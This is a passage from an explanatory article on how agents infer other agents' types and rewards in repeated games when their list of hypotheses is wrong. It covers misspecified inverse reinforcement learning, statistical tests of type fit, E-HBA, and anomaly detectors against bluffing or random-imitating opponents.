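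It may never settle. Suppose Alice plays tit-for-tat, Bob's list again has only the 95% and 5% types, and his payoffs are:

| | Alice cooperates | Alice defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bob cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Bob defects | 4 | 0 |

If Bob considers only the current round, he defects when he thinks Alice is more likely than not to cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.6 on the 95% type, and neither player slips. He defects, Alice copies him, and after three rounds he believes she is the 5% type. He then cooperates for three rounds, she copies that too, and his probability on the 95% type returns to 0.6. This cycle repeats forever, with that probability ranging from 0.004 to 0.97. He averages 1.83 points per round, although cooperating every time would earn him 3.

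### A missing utility function

Bob can be wrong about what Alice values, how she turns values into actions, or what she believes. These errors have different symptoms.

In one case, Alice wants to keep the two players' running totals equal, but Bob considers only the Selfish, Altruistic and Bayesian Reciprocator types. Alice gives when she is ahead and keeps when she is behind or level. If Bob moves first in the Give-Keep game, his gift puts her 4 points ahead, and her gift in return brings them level again. This pattern repeats, and Bob settles on a probability of about 0.67 that she is a Reciprocator. He is wrong about her type, but the mistake doesn't reduce his payoff.

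If Alice moves first, they are already level, so she keeps. Bob keeps in reply, she keeps again, and he is now 99% sure that she is Selfish. From then on neither of them gives. His forecasts are again correct, but he does not know that she would return any gift he made, and that each exchange would earn him 2 points. Had he moved first, he would have concluded that the same Alice was probably a Reciprocator.

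### A wrong choice model

Bob can identify Alice's type correctly and still predict her choices badly if his choice model is wrong. Suppose Alice is a Reciprocator whose choices follow softmax with a precision of 1, so she gives 62% of the time while her belief about Bob is 0.5. If Bob assumes she slips 5% of the time, he expects her to give 95% of the time, which is 33 points too high. With this short list of types, he still draws the right conclusion about her values, because "Reciprocator" fits her choices better than "Selfish".

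With a finer set of hypotheses, a small error in the choice model can distort the inferred values too. Suppose Alice can give up 1 point now so that Bob gains 5 points in 50 rounds, and she refuses. If Bob thinks she discounts the future by 1% per round, the gift is worth about 3 points today, and he concludes that her welfare weight λ is below 0.33. If she really discounts by 5%, the gift is worth only 0.38 points today, and her refusal is consistent with any λ below 2.6, including λ = 1, where she values his payoff as much as her own.

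In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of human choice will ever be free of such errors. Most methods assume that people discount at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, despite a large body of evidence against both assumptions. The observer may also be wrong about which options the person had. If Alice has no points left to give and Bob doesn't know it, he will treat each "keep" as 19-to-1 evidence that she is selfish. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that mistakes of this kind can be catastrophic.

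In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask how far the inferred rewards can be from the true ones when the choice model is slightly wrong. The raw difference between reward values is a poor measure of this distance, because doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, while flipping the signs of very small rewards reverses every preference but barely changes the values. They therefore remove differences that can't affect how the agent ranks its options and rescale both reward functions to the same size before comparing them. They conclude that very mild errors in the choice model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

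This result describes what can happen, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate also cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong choice models produced large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Improving a choice model is therefore worthwhile, although it does not guarantee that the errors will be small.

### A wrong model of the other's beliefs

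In the third case, Bob has the right list of possible payoffs but misjudges how Alice thinks about him. Alon and colleagues simulate this in a 12-round zero-sum game. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, whose entries are Alice's gains. Alice chooses the row and may know which table was picked. Bob chooses the column and never knows. Neither sees any payoffs until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
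|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Bob assumes that Alice doesn't model him and that she expects him to play each of his three columns equally often. If she knew which table was real, such an Alice would choose the top row in table 1, where it averages 2 points and the bottom row averages 0.67, and the bottom row in table 2. So if Bob sees her choose the bottom row, he infers table 2 and plays Left, expecting to lose nothing. But an Alice who can simulate his reasoning chooses the bottom row in table 1 and gets 4 points when he plays Left. In the simulations, the gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, and the largest possible gap in a single round is 8.

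Bob may not notice his mistake by comparing Alice's moves with his predictions, since she can keep acting just as one of the types in his model set would. He has misread the reason for her moves, and in this game he learns how much this hurt him only at the end.

### When a wrong list is harmless and when it traps the agent

Albrecht and colleagues ask when an agent can complete a task despite having the wrong types. In their example, Alice alternates between two actions, L and R, starting with L. Bob considers two types, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts her correctly only about half the time in the long run. But if Bob only needs to match Alice's action once, he succeeds by the second round, when both types correctly predict R.

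Now suppose that Bob's list contains only one type, which alternates starting with R. He always predicts Alice's next action incorrectly, so he prepares the wrong action. If he allows for slips, his belief in this type stays at 1 however often its predictions fail, because the list has no other type, and he never completes the task. He would succeed at once if he did the opposite of what he thinks is right.

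Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types "critical" if it can lead the agent into an endless loop in which it believes its actions could finish the task, when finishing actually requires other actions. If the set is not critical and the agent takes only actions that could really lead to success, it keeps some chance of finishing whenever an agent that knew the true types would have one.

The strongest guarantee they describe is that the agent is as likely to finish within any given number of steps as an agent that knows the true types. This holds if the two agents' progress through the task matches in probability at every stage, a relation known as probabilistic bisimulation. Designers can check for this relation with standard software, but only in advance and only if they know the true types. The check can therefore help them decide whether a simplified list of types is good enough for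 familiar partners, but it is of little use with strangers.

The guarantees also concern tasks that the agent either completes or doesn't. In a game with payoffs in every round, a wrong list can lower an agent's payoffs without trapping it completely, as happened to the Bob who kept switching between cooperation and defection. A wrong list can also be good enough. Qi and Vul's inferring agents did best across all 2×2 games even though they had no correct model of tit-for-tat or of each other.

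### Assumed profiles in a rescue team

A wrong list can also mislead an outsider trying to learn what the members of a team want. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) presents a method called MIRL-ToM. It first estimates what each member would have believed about the others at every step, by applying Bayes' rule to a list of possible reward profiles. It then infers each member's rewards, assuming the member was responding to those beliefs.

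The test was a simulated search-and-rescue task with a medic and an explorer. The medic could prepare victims for evacuation and call for help, but both agents had to be present to evacuate anyone. Wu and colleagues recorded 16 runs of 25 steps by agents with known rewards, then tried to recover those rewards under four assumptions about what each agent believed its teammate wanted. The last two columns total the differences between behaviour under the recovered rewards and the recorded behaviour, in measures such as the number of searches and evacuations. Rerunning the agents with their true rewards gave differences of 2.38 and 2.25 due to chance alone.

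| Assumed profiles of the teammate | Difference for the medic | Difference for the explorer |
|---|---|---|
| The true one only | 4.52 | 3.06 |
| The opposite of the true one only | Inference did not converge | Inference did not converge |
| True, opposite and random, with updating | 7.53 | 2.13 |
| Random, task-only and social-only, with updating | 4.50 | 1.26 |

The second assumption failed because the medic's and explorer's work depended on each other. No set of rewards could explain why a medic would wait for an explorer who was supposedly trying to avoid rescuing people. But listing the opposite profile alongside the true one did little harm, because updating soon gave the opposite profile a very low probability.

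The last row is the most encouraging because the inferred rewards reproduced the behaviour about as well as in the other successful runs, even though the list lacked the true profile. But the test was fairly easy, since the task-only profile kept only the true task weights and the social-only profile kept only the true social weights, so together they contained most of the true profile. Wu and colleagues didn't check whether the differences between rows were statistically significant.

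Similar behaviour also didn't mean similar rewards. The medic's true weight on evacuation was 0.63, but the three successful runs estimated it at between 0.25 and 0.28, even when the assumed profile was correct. The explorer's true weight on going to a teammate who called for help was 0.25, and the estimates were 0.01, 0.62 and 0.26. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method relies heavily on the initial profiles.

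### Testing whether any type fits

A posterior can't show that the whole list is wrong, because it only compares the listed types with each other. Bob also needs to check how surprising Alice's behaviour would be if she were a given type. In the first example, six cooperations and four defections raised his odds for the 95% type to 361 to 1. But an agent that cooperates 95% of the time would defect four or more times in only about one of every 1,000 ten-round games.

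That calculation is easy because the type's probabilities never change. For types that react to the history of play, Albrecht and colleagues developed a test that runs alongside the game:

1. In every round, draw an action that an agent of the supposed type might have taken, and add it to an artificial history.
2. Score the real and artificial histories by how well each fits the type, and take the difference.
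3. Do the same for a number of further artificial histories, to learn how much such differences vary by chance.
4. Reject the type if the real difference would be very unlikely by chance. Albrecht and colleagues used a threshold of 1%.

One of their scores divides the probability the type gave to the observed action by that of its most likely action, then averages the result over all rounds. For the 95% type, the score would average 0.95 if the type were correct, but only 0.62 if Alice cooperated 60% of the time. Bob can also test his whole list at once by treating the mixture of types, weighted by his current beliefs, as a single type.

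The first experiments used agents that followed random sequences of probabilities and ignored the other player. In 1,000 games of 10,000 rounds, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one, the test's accuracy was often close to 100%. Accuracy averaged 90% with ten artificial histories, improved by up to 10 points with 50, and hardly changed further with 100. It also depended on the choice of score. A score that compared only the overall frequencies of actions was very bad at detecting wrong hypotheses, because every random agent used each action about equally often in the long run. The test took less than 10 milliseconds per round, even with 20 possible actions.

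When agents reacted to the other player, the test still accepted correct hypotheses reliably but often failed to reject wrong ones. It can only use the behaviour that Bob happens to provoke. If he always cooperates, he will never discover that a tit-for-tat player isn't an unconditional cooperator. Detection improved considerably when the testing agent chose its own actions at random, especially against decision trees, but it remained fairly poor against neural networks, some of which differed only very slightly from the hypothesis. Random moves also lower Bob's payoff, so he has to weigh that loss against the value of checking his list.

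### Falling back on experience

Bob learns from a failed test that his list is wrong, but not what to do next. He could rely less on predictions and more on what has worked so far. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) combines HBA with "expert algorithms", which choose among a few ready-made strategies for the agent's own play according to how much each has earned.

Past earnings can be misleading when the other player adapts. Suppose Alice cooperates only if Bob has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. If he tries cooperation for two or three rounds, it looks worse than defection, although it would be better in the long run. HBA would see this if Alice's type were on its list and it planned far enough ahead. E-HBA therefore mixes both sources of information:

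value of a strategy = (1 − C) × average past payoff + C × predicted future payoff

C, the agent's confidence in its types, is the same ratio of probabilities as the score above, weighted by the agent's beliefs. If Bob were nearly certain of the 95% type and Alice cooperated 60% of the time, C would fall to about 0.62.

Albrecht and colleagues tested this in the same 78 games as their study of priors, for 5,000 rounds each, with five types on the list. When the true type was on the list, E-HBA improved the expert algorithms by up to 15%, though plain HBA did better still. When the true type was missing, HBA often ended up playing at random, because Alice had done something that had zero probability under every listed type, which left HBA's posterior undefined. E-HBA did substantially better than HBA in this case, and about as well as the expert algorithms alone. It sometimes beat them when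 the list contained a type similar to the true one.

This is direct evidence that an agent can keep most of the benefit of a good list while limiting the damage from a bad one. The main drawback was that E-HBA took roughly ten times as much computing time as the original algorithms, though the researchers had not optimised their code. Two expert algorithms that track total instead of average payoffs sometimes did significantly worse with E-HBA than without it.

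### Adding a type that learns

Bob can also add a type to his list whose behaviour he estimates as they interact. Albrecht and colleagues point out that if this learned model becomes accurate, the list eventually stops being critical. In the example where Alice alternates, any standard method would soon learn her pattern, and Bob's beliefs would shift towards the learned model.

In the simplest version for the 60% example, Alice cooperates at some fixed rate, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. After six cooperations and four defections, this type predicts cooperation with probability 7/12, or 0.58, and those ten moves are 94 times as likely under it as under the 95% type. Even if Bob had given it a prior of only 0.01, its posterior would now be 0.66.

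It also does little harm when the true type is in the model set. If Alice is the 95% type and cooperates ten times in a row, the evidence favours the correct type by 6.6 to 1, and the two types' forecasts differ by only 3 percentage points.

Learning takes longer if Alice's behaviour depends on the past. A rule that responds to both players' last move has 4 probabilities to estimate, and one that responds to the last three rounds has 64. A 100-round game then gives fewer than two observations per probability on average. A learned rule also doesn't carry over to a game with different payoffs, and an agent that adapts to whatever rule it sees can be extorted.

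Wu and colleagues suggest adding the rewards inferred in one pass to the list of reward profiles for the next, and repeating this until the results stop changing. They leave testing this method to future work. If the first pass infers badly wrong rewards, the new profile could be wrong too.

### A catch-all type

A catch-all is cruder than a learned model. It gives every action the same probability, so no behaviour can rule it out. In the 60% example, it forecasts cooperation at 0.50, which is 10 points too low, while the 95% type's forecast is 35 points too high. After six cooperations and four defections, the evidence favours the catch-all over the 95% type by 213 to 1. At first, the evidence also favours it over the learned model, which puts some of its probability on rates far from the truth. With typical data, the learned model overtakes it after a little over 100 observations.

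The catch-all lets Bob recognise when to stop trusting his other types, but it is a poor basis for choosing actions if he treats it as a real agent. A coin-tosser doesn't respond to anything he does, so in a prisoner's dilemma his best reply is to defect. If the unlisted partner would have returned his cooperation, he loses that cooperation by defecting. A catch-all also undermines C, the confidence measure in E-HBA. All its actions are equally likely, so whatever Alice does has the highest probability available, and C moves towards 1 as the catch-all's probability rises.

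A clever opponent can also imitate a catch-all type to avoid being identified. Alon and colleagues intended the random sender in their ultimatum game as an ordinary type, but it works like a catch-all because it makes every sequence of offers equally likely. Senders that posed as random kept, on average, between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

### Leaving Bayesian best response behind

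Alon and colleagues' anomaly detector is a response to this kind of exploitation. After each round, the receiver carries out two checks on every type:

- Whether the sequence of offers looks typical. The receiver simulates many sequences from the type, compresses them with an ordinary file-compression program, and compares the results with the real sequence. A run of nearly identical offers compresses much more than random offers would.
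- Whether its total reward so far lies within the range it would expect from that type.

If a type fails either check, the receiver excludes it for the rest of the game. The receiver plans as usual while at least one type remains. Once none remain, it ignores its posterior and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, that policy is to refuse every further offer, which leaves both players with nothing.

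The receiver refuses money as a threat, against its own immediate interest, because refusing is never the best reply to a random sender. A sender that can simulate the receiver can predict when the detector will go off, so it has to imitate randomness more convincingly, with more varied offers and a higher total. At one setting, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

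The detector does more to reduce inequality than to raise the receiver's reward. At some settings the receiver earned about as much as it would have without the detector, and at others it lost more than half its reward. Strict settings also made the receiver reject senders that really were random, which gained it nothing. No setting was best against every kind of sender. The rule that a type can never return once ruled out adds to the risk of false alarms. If the two checks each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a correct type in every round, that type would be ruled out within 12 rounds in 71% of games. The real checks overlap from round to round, so their figure would be lower.

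A similar detector worked in the game with two hidden payoff tables. A Bob who sees through Alice's bluff can exploit it. When she plays the bottom row in table 1, he plays Right and gains 2 points each time. Without the detector, she attributes his choices to noise and keeps bluffing. With it, she recognises that he isn't the naive opponent she expected and switches to the honest row because its worst case is better. Bob's best reply is then Middle, and both score 0.

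The threat works only if the other player can foresee it. If Alice is an honest partner of an unfamiliar kind, she has no reason to expect that an unusual move will end cooperation. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can overreact to an innocent mistake, a slightly wrong prior, or even a partner who is more generous than expected, and they compare the result to paranoia. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of fit, so the agent could respond more mildly to weak evidence.
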